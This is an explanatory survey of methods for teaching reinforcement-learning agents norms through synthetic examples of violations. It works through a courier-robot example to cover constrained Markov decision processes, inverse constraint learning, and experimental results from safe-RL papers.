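# Teaching reinforcement-learning agents norms from synthetic examples of violations

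## What does it mean to teach a norm by examples of its violation?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The reward usually describes a task, such as delivering a parcel or winning a game. Agents that work among people also have to follow norms, which are standards that forbid, require or permit a type of action, possibly with exceptions. One way to teach an agent a norm is to train it on machine-generated negative examples, which are pieces of behaviour labelled "violation", instead of waiting for people to catch real misconduct. This approach is appealing partly for safety reasons. OpenAI released *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for research on safe learning, in the hope that a self-driving car might learn to avoid accidents without having any.

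Teaching norms by examples of their violation is a family of methods that developed separately, with no single founding paper or algorithm of that name. Some researchers infer unknown constraints from the behaviour of agents that obey them. Others turn written rules into programs that flag violations during training. Developers of language models use generated misconduct in post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. In alignment theory, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, Stuart Armstrong made a proposal of this sort in 2017. Each method has a source of behaviour, a way to decide that the behaviour breaks a norm, and training that moves the agent away from it.

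### A courier with three routes

The standard model of a reinforcement-learning task is the Markov decision process. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis on agents that follow norms, defines it with four parts: a set of states, the actions available to the agent in each state, the probability of moving from one state to another after an action, and a reward for each move. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so anything from the past that still matters must be part of the state.

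Suppose a courier robot carries a parcel from a depot to a customer's door. Its state is its position and whether it still carries the parcel, and its actions are steps in some direction. It receives a reward of 20 for a delivery and loses 1 for every step. A trajectory is one complete sequence of states and actions, from the depot to the door. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

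The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the size of the effect with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. When a task has a known end, $\gamma$ can be 1, as it is for the courier. Three routes lead to the customer.

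| Route | Steps | Return | Crosses the garden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 6 | 20 − 6 = 14 | Yes |
| Yard | 8 | 20 − 8 = 12 | No |
| Road | 10 | 20 − 10 = 10 | No |

An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. A common way to find it is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the algorithm corrects the estimate:

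$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

Here $s'$ is the new state and $\alpha$, the learning rate, sets the size of each correction. Suppose the robot has taken one step towards the garden and has already learned that the best route from there is worth 15 (20 for the delivery, minus 1 for each of the five remaining steps). The step it took had a reward of −1, so the estimate for heading into the garden moves towards 14. The estimate for heading to the yard moves towards 12, and the one for the road towards 10. The robot then picks the direction with the highest estimate.

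Suppose we add a norm that couriers must not cross the garden. The garden is a shortcut and the reward has no penalty for crossing it, so the optimal policy crosses it on every trip. More training only makes the robot cross more reliably, because it has learned its reward correctly and the reward omits the norm.

The same thing happens in richer simulations such as Safety Gym, where robots have to reach goals or push objects through a cluttered space. The robots that OpenAI trained on task reward alone often ran into the clutter. Ray, Achiam and Amodei included these agents in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced Safety Gym, to check that doing well at the task did not automatically lead to safe behaviour.

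### What a norm contains

Norms can be written compactly in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) takes obligation as the basic notion, writing $O(p)$ for "$p$ must hold", and derives the others from it. Prohibiting $p$ means requiring that $p$ not hold, so $F(p) \equiv O(\neg p)$. The courier's norm is $F(\text{garden})$, or equivalently $O(\neg\text{garden})$.

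Permission can be weak or strong. Crossing the yard is weakly permitted because no rule forbids it ($P(p) \equiv \neg O(\neg p)$). A strong permission is an explicit rule that makes an exception to a prohibition, such as "a courier may cross the garden if the owner has invited it in". In the logic that Neufeld and colleagues use, most rules are defeasible, meaning that they hold unless another rule defeats them. Strict rules have no exceptions, so if the rule against crossing the garden were strict, the owner's invitation would change nothing.

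Some duties arise only after someone breaks another duty. Logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations. For example, if the courier does cross the garden, it must stay off the flower beds and tell the owner. These norms are awkward to teach because they apply in situations that the main norm was supposed to prevent.

Another kind of rule, called a constitutive norm, determines what counts as what. In Alcaraz's example, leaving a shop with an unpaid item counts as stealing it, unless the person is the manager. Such rules connect a word in the norm to what a sensor can detect. Before trajectories can be labeled, someone has to decide, for example, whether rolling one wheel over the edge of the lawn counts as crossing the garden.

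Neufeld and colleagues doubt that policies learned from reward capture all this well. Training by reward and penalty easily misses conflicts between norms of different priority, exceptions and contrary-to-duty obligations, and a designer who builds the norm into the learned policy has to retrain from scratch whenever the norm changes. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*. Their example is an email agent that negotiates a deal and must never disclose the private content of the messages it handles. The norm covers forwarding, quoting, paraphrasing and forms of disclosure that nobody has seen yet. It also rules out certain reasons for disclosing. A stalled deal is no reason to disclose, however valuable the deal, although a threat to somebody's safety might be. They argue that a reward can register disclosure only as a penalty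 of a certain size. In the courier's case, the norm makes the two steps saved irrelevant, whereas a reward can only weigh a penalty against them.

Alcaraz makes a similar distinction and applies it to AJAR, Alcaraz's earlier framework, which turned ethical judgements into numbers and combined them with the task reward. Alcaraz thinks this approach may suit ethical questions that call for compromise, but not norms, because complying with a norm is an obligation rather than a preference to trade off.

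### Penalties and constraints

The obvious fix is to subtract a penalty $p$ from the reward whenever the courier crosses the garden. The garden route then returns $14 - p$ and the yard route still returns 12, so the yard is the better choice for any $p$ above 2. With $p = 3$, for example, the garden route returns only 11, and the courier takes the yard.

Then someone locks the yard gate. The robot must now choose between the garden at 11 and the road at 10, so it goes through the garden again. The penalty that worked on one map fails on another, although the norm is the same. Ray and colleagues make the general point that a designer cannot work out the right penalty from the desired level of safety before running the algorithm. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large.

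The second failure is that a large penalty can teach the robot not to move at all. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 and the robot, still clumsy, strays into the garden on one trip in fifty. The penalty then averages 20 per trip, more than the yard route earns, so a robot that can sit in the depot for a return of 0 does better by never setting out. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) warn in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* that large negative rewards can destabilise training and produce agents that do not move.

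The usual alternative is the constrained Markov decision process. It leaves the reward alone and adds a separate cost function $c$, which scores how far an action violates the norm, together with a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among the policies $\pi$ whose expected cost stays within $d$. With several norms, each gets its own cost function and limit. Ray and colleagues proposed this as the main formalism for safe exploration. *CSPO* (2026), which presents a newer training algorithm, still starts from the same definition.

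For the courier, let $c$ be 1 on entering the garden and 0 otherwise, and set $d = 0$. This rules out the garden route, so the best remaining policy takes the yard, for a return of 12. If the gate is locked, the best policy takes the road, for a return of 10, and no number needs retuning.

In practice the distinction between constraints and penalties is less clear, because many algorithms enforce a constraint through a penalty. OpenAI explains the difference with a car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets a fixed fine, and if trips pay well enough, the car may earn more by driving recklessly. In the constrained version, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises or lowers the fine until the car meets that rate.

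The limit applies to the expected cost, so a policy can satisfy it and still trespass on some trips. With $d = 0.1$, the best courier policy takes the garden on one trip in ten and the yard on the other nine, for an average return of $0.1 \times 14 + 0.9 \times 12 = 12.2$. Only $d = 0$ means "never", because costs cannot be negative and an average of zero therefore leaves no room for a violation of any positive probability. Ray and colleagues list stricter variants, such as a cap on the probability that total cost exceeds some amount, a cap on the average over the worst outcomes, or a separate limit in every state. They also note that the formalism describes which policies are acceptable but not how to reach one without violations on the way. An agent that learns by trial and error may trespass many times before it has a policy that doesn't.

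Costs can express at least part of the deontic vocabulary. An exception is easy, since $c$ can be 0 whenever the owner has invited the courier in. The duty to report a trespass can become a second cost function, provided that the state records the trespass. But once a policy stops trespassing, it gets no further practice at reporting, so the duty most relevant after a failure gets the least training.

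The larger problem is that somebody still has to write $c$. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward function to the cost function. They answer that designers can learn a cost function from data, just as they can learn a reward function, and that separating prohibitions from goals should make what is learned easier to reuse. A reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another, whereas "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. They offered this as a conjecture. It is plausible, but it depends on where the data come from. For a prohibition, the most direct data are examples of people or machines breaking it.

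### What makes a negative example synthetic

A negative example consists of a piece of behaviour and a label that marks it as a violation. The generator, which may be a planner, a simulator or a language model, produces the behaviour. The labeller is whatever decides that the behaviour breaks the norm. An example is synthetic if a machine supplied the behaviour, the label or both. Although the agent in training is also a machine, behaviour it produces while practising its task does not count as synthetic, because a generator did not make it as training material.

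Having people label machine-generated behaviour is the case closest to ordinary learning from human feedback, in which people judge an agent's outputs and a reward model learns to predict their judgements. A planner might draw a hundred routes around the customer's house, many of them through the garden, and the customer would mark the ones that count as trespass. This provides examples of violations without a robot having to damage the lawn, and the customer still decides the doubtful cases.

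In the reverse arrangement, the agent produces the behaviour and a program labels the violations. Yang and colleagues used this arrangement in HazardWorld, a benchmark in which an agent collects objects while obeying a restriction in plain English. The training set for its grid version pairs 10,000 randomly generated maps with 787 such restrictions. When the agent steps onto a forbidden tile, such as lava, the environment program registers a cost of 1. Crowd workers received the details of each restriction and wrote it in their own words.

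Neufeld and colleagues built a more elaborate labeller for the video game Pac-Man, with norms such as a "vegan" rule against eating ghosts. Their supervisor program contains a theorem prover that works out which norms apply in the current situation, including exceptions, and logs every violation along with its circumstances. The supervisor overrides forbidden moves but does not teach the agent to avoid them. In Neufeld's later agent, as Alcaraz describes it, labels on each state determine whether a violation has occurred, and the agent uses the result to update its policy.

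Some violations can't be identified from the current state alone. One restriction in HazardWorld forbids walking on water after walking on grass, so the same step onto a water tile can be allowed on one trajectory and a violation on another. The labeller therefore needs the history, and a negative example of such a norm has to be a sequence of actions rather than a single one.

When machines supply both the behaviour and its label, a planner deliberately sends the courier robot through the garden and a program compares the robot's coordinates with the garden's boundary. Alternatively, there is no separate check, and the example counts as a violation because the generator was instructed to produce one. Full automation is the cheapest arrangement and the easiest to scale, but it also makes mistakes hardest to notice. If the boundary on the map is a metre off, every label near the fence is wrong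 in the same direction, and nobody reviews individual examples to catch the error.

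## How can violations be inferred from compliant behaviour?

When following a norm means giving up reward, an agent's compliant behaviour is evidence of what it avoids. Suppose a courier never breaks a neighbourhood's unwritten rules. If the courier passes over a route that would have earned more reward, it probably had some other reason to avoid that route. A learner that finds such routes can use them as negative examples, even though nobody has committed a violation.

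### What forgone reward reveals

Suppose the learner observes a demonstrator, an agent whose behaviour it takes as a model, deliver a parcel through the yard for a return of 12. The learner knows the reward and has a map, so it can plan the garden route and calculate a return of 14. A demonstrator that wanted reward and was free to cross the garden would have taken that route, so the learner labels it a violation. This example of a violation is fully synthetic because the learner generated the route with a planner and labelled it by comparing returns.

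The road provides no such evidence. It returns only 10, so the demonstrator would have avoided it whether or not a rule forbade it. If the neighbours also ban couriers from the road, this demonstration can't reveal the ban. The method finds a prohibition only if obeying it lowers the demonstrator's return.

In general, let $\xi_E$ be the demonstrated trajectory and $\xi$ any other trajectory that the demonstrator could physically have followed between the same two places. Then

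$$G(\xi) > G(\xi_E) \;\Rightarrow\; \xi \text{ breaks a hidden constraint.}$$

This holds only if the demonstrator obeys the constraint, and three further assumptions have to be true.

The learner must know the demonstrator's reward. Suppose people in the yard tip the courier 3 per visit and the learner doesn't know about the tips. The yard is then worth 15, so the demonstrator prefers it to the garden, and the learner wrongly infers that the garden is banned. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, assume a known reward because it is hard to tell whether observed behaviour obeys a constraint, pursues a reward or does both. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) treats this assumption as too restrictive, along with the assumption that all demonstrations come from one type of expert.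 Its method sorts demonstrations into groups and learns separate reward weights for each group and constraints that all groups share.

The demonstrator must also be close to optimal. A new courier who hasn't discovered the garden shortcut will avoid it just as reliably as one who respects the norm. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) allows for this by assuming that the demonstration's cost exceeds that of the best permitted trajectory by at most a fraction $\delta$. A trajectory then counts as a certain violation only if its cost is less than $c(\xi_E)/(1+\delta)$. Suppose cost is the number of steps, and the yard route takes 8 steps and the garden route 6. With $\delta = 0.25$ the threshold is 6.4, so the garden route still counts as a certain violation. With $\delta = 0.5$ the threshold is 5.3, so it no longer does.

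Finally, the learner's model of the world must be correct. If a wall crosses the garden and the map omits it, the demonstrator could not have taken the shortcut, and the learner mistakes the wall for a norm. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which this confusion is useful. An expert takes the longer of two bridges because a lion occupies the shorter one. The learner's simulator contains no lion, but the learner can still work out that it should avoid the shorter bridge, without knowing why. A norm, a hazard and a wall can all produce the same behaviour, so the learner can infer where the demonstrator does not go, but not the reason. This is a problem for norms that have exceptions or that depend on the agent's reasons.

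### Which part of the route is forbidden?

Comparing returns labels a whole route, but most of its cells may be permitted. Suppose the garden route has three cells that the yard route doesn't share: the garden gate, the lawn and the terrace. At least one of them must be forbidden, so there are $2^3 - 1 = 7$ possible sets of forbidden cells.

Another safe demonstration can narrow this down. Suppose the courier delivers seeds to a shed just inside the garden gate, without stepping on the lawn or the terrace. The gate must be permitted, so 3 possibilities remain for what is forbidden: the lawn, the terrace, or both.

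Chou and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm. They divide the space into cells and give each cell $z$ an unknown value $O(z)$, which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 otherwise. Each demonstration and each generated violation then adds a condition:

$$\sum_{z \in \text{demonstration}} O(z) = 0, \qquad \sum_{z \in \text{generated violation}} O(z) \ge 1$$

For the courier, the garden route adds the constraint $O(\text{gate}) + O(\text{lawn}) + O(\text{terrace}) \ge 1$, and the seed delivery adds $O(\text{gate}) = 0$. An integer-programming solver searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. To test whether a cell is certainly forbidden, the algorithm sets its value to 0 and checks whether any solution remains. Neither the lawn nor the terrace is certainly forbidden, because either could be permitted if the other is forbidden.

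The generator is a sampling procedure called hit-and-run. It starts from a trajectory that scores better on the task objective than the demonstration, picks a random direction in the space of trajectories, moves a random distance while staying within the set of feasible trajectories that score better, and repeats. In the long run it samples this set evenly. It can also change a single point of the demonstration and keep the rest fixed. If the altered trajectory scores better, the new point must be forbidden, since every other point came from a safe demonstration.

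Chou and colleagues used a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region to measure how much the generated violations add. At the start, $2^{25}$ sets of forbidden cells are possible, or about 33.5 million. The grid is small enough that they could list every lower-cost trajectory instead of sampling.

| Demonstrations seen | Sets left using safe trajectories only | Sets left after adding generated violations |
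|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last 3 sets differ only in two uncertain cells, like the courier's lawn and terrace. No task in this grid has a lower-cost route through just one of these cells, so more demonstrations with the same cost function could not tell the sets apart.

Chou and colleagues also prove a more general limit. If an agent moves at most a distance $\Delta x$ per step, the learner can be certain only about cells within $\Delta x$ of the forbidden region's edge. To be certain that a cell is forbidden, it needs a trajectory whose other cells are all safe, and an agent can't reach the middle of a large garden without crossing more of the garden. In their experiments, the certain cells usually covered much less than the true region. Chou and colleagues filled in more of it by assuming that neighbouring cells tend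 to have the same status, but the result was no longer certain.

The researchers also tested the method with human drivers, who steered a simulated car around a box and between trees. They treated trajectories below 90% of the human driver's cost as certain violations. Between 90% and 100%, the assumed probability of a violation fell steadily from 1 to 0. The error was the highest in any of their experiments. They had expected this because some labels were bound to be wrong.

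### Learning the constraint and the policy together

A grid of cells is impractical for a simulated robot whose state consists of 27 numbers. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning replaces the grid with a neural network that classifies states and actions, and replaces the sampler with a policy trained to find high-reward trajectories.

Anwar and colleagues start from a formulation by Scobee and Sastry, which models the demonstrator as noisy. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ grows exponentially with its reward if it avoids the set $C$ of forbidden state-action pairs, and is zero otherwise:

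$$p(\tau \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}}{Z_C} \quad \text{if } \tau \text{ avoids } C$$

Here $\beta$ measures how reliably the demonstrator maximizes reward, and $Z_C$ is the sum of $e^{\beta r(\tau)}$ over all permitted trajectories. The learner looks for the $C$ that makes the demonstrations most probable.

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the courier has only these three routes. If nothing is forbidden, the probability of seeing the yard route is $e^{12}/(e^{14}+e^{12}+e^{10})$, or about 12%. Forbidding the garden raises it to 88%. Forbidding only the road raises it by a fraction of a percentage point, so a ban on the garden is by far the better explanation. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm greedily adds whichever constraint most raises the probability of the observed behaviour.

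However, once the garden is forbidden, also forbidding the road raises the probability from 88% to 100%. The objective always favours banning whatever the demonstrator didn't do. Anwar and colleagues therefore add a term that rewards the classifier for permitting things, so that it explains the demonstrations with as few constraints as possible.

Their classifier $\zeta_\theta$ gives each state-action pair a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted), and the score of a trajectory is the product of the scores along it. Training alternates between two steps:

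1. Train a policy to maximize reward under the current classifier, using a constrained reinforcement-learning algorithm.
2. Sample trajectories $\hat\tau$ from that policy and adjust the classifier's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta \Big[\, \operatorname{avg}_{\tau \in D} \log \zeta_\theta(\tau) \;-\; \operatorname{avg}_{\hat\tau \in S} \log \zeta_\theta(\hat\tau) \,\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $S$ is the set of sampled trajectories, and $\nabla_\theta$ gives the change in $\theta$ that increases the bracketed expression fastest. The left-hand term raises the scores of the demonstrations, and the right-hand term lowers the scores of the sampled trajectories. In the courier example, the first policy crosses the garden because the classifier permits everything. The update lowers the garden's score, so the next policy goes through the yard. Its trajectories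 now match the demonstrations, so the two terms cancel and learning stops. The policy acts as the generator, supplying trajectories that the demonstrator avoided.

Scobee and Sastry treat the constraint as absolute. If even one demonstration went through the garden, it would have probability zero under a garden ban, so the learner would have to permit the garden. Gaurav and colleagues require only that the demonstrator's average cost stay within a limit, partly because sensors are noisy and experts sometimes make mistakes.

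### One task forbids too much

The tendency to ban whatever the demonstrator didn't do is the main subject of Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. They describe constraint learning as a game between a policy and an opponent that chooses the constraint. If $J(\pi, f)$ is the expected total of a quantity $f$ under policy $\pi$, and $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy, the problem is

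$$\min_{\pi}\; J(\pi_E, r) - J(\pi, r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{c}\; J(\pi, c) - J(\pi_E, c) \le 0$$

The policy is trained to maximise reward while being at least as safe as the demonstrator under every candidate constraint $c$. The opponent searches for the constraint under which the policy is least safe compared with the demonstrator. Training algorithms commonly encourage varied behaviour, so the policy occasionally visits every reachable state. The opponent can then make the policy appear less safe by forbidding every state that the demonstrator didn't visit. A courier trained under such a constraint could deliver to the one customer in the demonstrations, but every route to the next customer might be forbidden.

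Their remedy is to learn one constraint from several tasks with different rewards. If a demonstrator takes the road to reach another customer, the road must be permitted. No demonstrator crosses the garden, whichever customer the parcel is for, which suggests that the garden is forbidden.

Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but the true constraint gave a penalty of 1 for every step inside a wall. The learner saw demonstrations of 10 tasks with different starts and goals. A network trained on one task learned extra walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate networks and combining their outputs, by averaging or taking the highest value, also failed. A single network trained on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the maze.

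This is good evidence that variety matters, although the experts in the experiment were policies trained on the true constraint. Exact recovery is also demanding, since one of their conditions for it requires as many distinct optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, or 100 for a 5-by-5 grid with four moves. Kim and colleagues argue that exact recovery is usually unnecessary, because a policy only needs the constraint to be correct where its reward might lead it. With noisy experts, their method did not recover the true constraint exactly, but the resulting policy earned more reward than the experts and was just as safe.

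Varied demonstrations are hard to collect, and researchers have looked for ways to rely less on variety. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) notes that methods that learn from a fixed set of demonstrations may need many of them, and tests an active alternative on simulated vehicles and a real robot arm. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses the multi-task method to train control barrier functions, which keep a controlled system inside a safe region.

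### Treating generated behaviour as unlabelled

Another response to over-forbidding is to stop treating every state in a generated trajectory as a violation. The garden route, for example, includes the path out of the depot, which is plainly allowed. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (Peng and Billard, 2024) treats demonstrated states as permitted and generated states as unlabelled, meaning they may be either permitted or forbidden.

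They first train an ordinary classifier to tell demonstrated states from generated ones. Then they assume that every permitted state has the same chance $f$ of carrying the label "demonstrated". It follows that

$$\Pr(\text{demonstrated} \mid s) = f \cdot \Pr(\text{permitted} \mid s)$$

A state is therefore more likely permitted than forbidden when the classifier's score exceeds $0.5f$, rather than 0.5. The correction matters for states that appear in both sets, such as the path out of the depot. If that path appears equally often in both, the classifier scores it at 0.5, which is exactly the uncorrected threshold. Peng and Billard used thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3, under which the path is clearly permitted.

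The assumption is strong, because it requires the generator and the demonstrator to behave alike everywhere outside the forbidden region. It fails if, for example, the demonstrations include no delivery to the shed. Only generated routes then pass through the garden gate, so the classifier will give the gate the same low score as the lawn, even though the gate is permitted.

Peng and Billard made two other changes to the loop. Their learner discards generated trajectories that don't earn sufficiently more than the demonstration, because a badly trained policy visits places that aren't forbidden. It also stores the states most likely to be forbidden. Otherwise, once the courier's policy avoids the garden, no new examples come from there, and later updates may gradually shift the classifier back towards permitting it. In three simulated tasks, the method recovered two of the constraints, a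 pair of parallel walls and an irregular obstacle, better than the maximum-entropy method of Anwar and colleagues. On the third, a straight wall, the two methods performed about equally well.

Anwar and colleagues had reported that their method beat a plain classifier, judging by the reward and violations of the final policy. Peng and Billard reran the original code on one task, compared the learned constraints directly, and found them about equally accurate. The plain classifier's policy did worse because its scores of 0.5 on shared states kept adding cost, so the training algorithm kept raising the penalty. Violation counts therefore depend on how the policy was trained as well as on the quality of the constraint.

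### Generating violations in a learned model

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning usually needs a simulator or real-world practice, where the agent may commit the violations it is trying to learn about. Offline methods use recorded data instead, but the main earlier method, ICSDICE, needs recordings from policies that may have broken the constraint. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) removes this requirement with Counterfactual KKT, which learns the constraint from compliant demonstrations and a known reward.

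It begins by training a neural network $\hat f$ on the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action. This network serves as a private simulator. The method then takes a stretch of 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration and makes 64 altered versions of its actions by adding random noise:

$$a_h^{(k)} = \text{clip}\big(a_h + \sigma\,\epsilon_h^{(k)},\, -1,\, 1\big)$$

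Here $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise, and clipping keeps each action within the robot's limits. The noise scale $\sigma$ was 0.8 for simple mazes and 2 for simulated robots. The learned model predicts where each altered sequence leads, so no robot has to carry it out.

Most random changes make the behaviour worse, and these are no use as evidence. To find the others, the method scores each altered rollout by its reward over the $H = 24$ steps plus an estimate $\hat V$ of what an expert could earn from the final state:

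$$\hat J^{(k)} = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h r(s_h^{(k)}, a_h^{(k)}) + \gamma^H \hat V(s_H^{(k)})$$

The method scores the demonstrator's own actions in the same way, running them through the same model from the same starting state. An altered rollout becomes a negative example if it scores higher than the demonstrator's actions. Without $\hat V$, the method would also keep rollouts that gain reward for a few steps but end in a bad position, such as one where a courier hurries down a dead end.

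The argument for this rule is the same as for the garden route. Suppose the demonstrator is optimal and both the model and $\hat V$ are exact. If a better-scoring rollout contained no violation, the demonstrator could have earned more by following it and then continuing in the best permitted way. That contradicts its optimality, so the rollout must contain at least one violation. Zhang and colleagues don't expect these conditions to hold exactly in practice and treat the rule as an approximation.

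The learned constraint $\hat c$ is positive for forbidden states and zero or negative for permitted ones. For the rollouts it keeps, the method minimizes a margin loss:

$$L_{CF} = \frac{\sum_k w_k \max\{m - \bar c_k,\, 0\}^2}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The weight $w_k$ is 1 for a kept rollout and 0 for any other, $\bar c_k$ is the average of $\hat c$ along the rollout, and $m$ is the margin. With $m = 1$, a kept rollout with an average of 0.2 adds $0.8^2 = 0.64$ to the sum, while one with an average above 1 adds nothing. The loss therefore pushes the average for each negative example up to the margin, where the rollout is clearly classed as forbidden, but no further.

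A second loss uses only the demonstrations and is based on the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which the best solution of a constrained problem has to satisfy. If the demonstrator could have gained reward by moving in some direction but didn't, a constraint must have blocked that direction. For example, a courier who walks along the garden fence, when every step inward would shorten the trip, shows roughly where the boundary lies. The loss penalizes departures from the conditions and positive values of $\hat c$ on demonstrated states. It also discourages values far below zero on those states. Zhang and colleagues apply the conditions one step at a time, because training on whole trajectories was numerically unstable.

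#### How good are the generated violations?

In five tasks with simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues checked the kept rollouts against the true constraint, which the learner never saw. They then trained policies with the learned constraint and measured the average number of violating steps in 1,000-step episodes over 10 runs.

| Task | Forbidden | Kept rollouts with a real violation | Violating states in kept rollouts | Violations, Counterfactual KKT | Violations, ICSDICE |
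|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | Running faster than 0.5 | 100% | 85% | 2.8 | 87.5 |
| Ant, joint limit | Turning joints too fast | 100% | 100% | 15.3 | 82.3 |
| Hopper | Bending the foot too far | 92% | 75% | 17.6 | 110.6 |
| HalfCheetah | Going behind a line | 95% | 87% | 54.3 | 83.0 |
| Walker | Running faster than 1 | 100% | 97% | 74.3 | 170.1 |

The rule for keeping rollouts works well here, but the percentages should be compared with how often ordinary data breaks the constraint. In the Walker task, about 74% of the transitions in the benchmark's ordinary suboptimal data break it, so a generator could score highly without much skill. The margin loss also applies to the average of a whole rollout, although the argument shows only that at least one step in it is a violation. In the Hopper task, this pushes the network to forbid a set of states even though a quarter of them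 are allowed.

Rollout length matters for constraints that take time to break. In the HalfCheetah task, none of the kept rollouts breaks the constraint at the first step, but 83% break it at the last, because a change in the robot's actions takes time to affect its position.

The final policies had 35% to 97% fewer violations than those trained with ICSDICE. Average return was higher on two tasks, with some trade-off between safety and return on the others. The constraint learner saw only compliant demonstrations, but the final policies were also trained on the suboptimal data, as in the ICSDICE benchmark. The result therefore shows that a learner can find a constraint without unsafe data, but not that the whole training process can do without it.

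Zhang and colleagues compared the learned and true forbidden regions in four two-dimensional mazes. They divided the area the two regions share by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. Counterfactual KKT averaged 0.71, against 0.43 for ICSDICE. A planner spent 4% to 9% of its time in forbidden areas when it used Counterfactual KKT's maps, and 14% to 21% when it used ICSDICE's. Even with the true map, it spent up to 6% of its time there because it cut across corners.

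#### Negative examples are not enough

The most instructive experiment removes one loss at a time. A network trained only on the generated violations was better on average than the full method at ranking forbidden states above permitted ones, but it classified every state in the benchmark data as forbidden. On HalfCheetah, the resulting policy avoided all violations by, in effect, doing nothing, and its return was −3, against 2,338 for the full method.

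Using only the demonstrations led to the opposite error, permitting too much, on four of the five tasks. On the first Ant task, for example, the network permitted 99% of the benchmark data, while the true constraint permits 77%. The network learned from the generated violations which states were worse, and the demonstrations helped it learn where to set the boundary between permitted and forbidden states. With both, the share of data it permitted was within about 12 percentage points of the true share on average, compared with 53 points using violations alone and 23 using demonstrations alone.

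#### When the reward or the model is wrong

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the known reward with a learned one. When they trained the reward network only to predict reward values, violations on HalfCheetah rose from 54.3 to 133.5, more than with ICSDICE. A network can predict these values with little error and still be badly wrong about how reward changes with the robot's actions, which the KKT conditions depend on. Training the network to match the slopes of the true reward as well reduced violations to 51.1, but this still requires knowing the true reward.

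Their mathematical analysis of errors in the learned model covers a simpler version of the method, in which the form of the constraint is known and only one number has to be learned. For instance, a robot might have to stay in front of a line whose position $\theta$ is unknown. From one demonstration per task, this version estimated −2.98 for a true value of −3 on HalfCheetah and found the exact value for a simulated quadcopter. It was much less accurate on the Ant, estimating −2.05 for a true value of −3. Zhang and colleagues link this error to demonstrations that fit the optimality conditions less well.

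Let $\hat\psi$ be the weights of the learned model and $\psi$ slightly different weights. Let $z^*$ collect the recovered $\theta$ and the auxiliary variables of the optimization, and let $F(z, \psi) = 0$ be the equations that determine them. Then

$$\|z^*(\psi) - z^*(\hat\psi)\| \;\le\; \big\|(\nabla_z F)^{-1}\,\nabla_\psi F\big\| \cdot \|\psi - \hat\psi\| \;+\; O\big(\|\psi - \hat\psi\|^2\big)$$

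A small change in the model moves the recovered constraint by at most a fixed multiple of that change, plus a much smaller remainder. The bound requires smooth equations with a well-behaved solution, and holds only near the weights that training found. If the model is badly wrong about the garden because no demonstration went there, the bound guarantees nothing. It also doesn't apply to the neural-network constraints in the table. Far from the demonstrations, the generated violations are only as reliable as the model's predictions, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation of the method.

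### Constraints that people can read

A neural network may avoid the right states without anyone being able to check what it has learned. *Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) keeps the alternating loop but expresses the constraints as logical rules. Its learner, SYMPLEX, combines a neural-network version of Q-learning with inductive logic programming, which finds general rules that cover a set of examples.

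The Q-learning agent first trains on the task. The system then picks a state-action pair that is optimal according to the agent's learned values but never occurs in the expert's trajectories, and treats it as a violation. The logic program searches for a general rule that covers this pair. Every pair that fits the rule then incurs a penalty, the agent trains again, and the system picks the next violation from the new policy.

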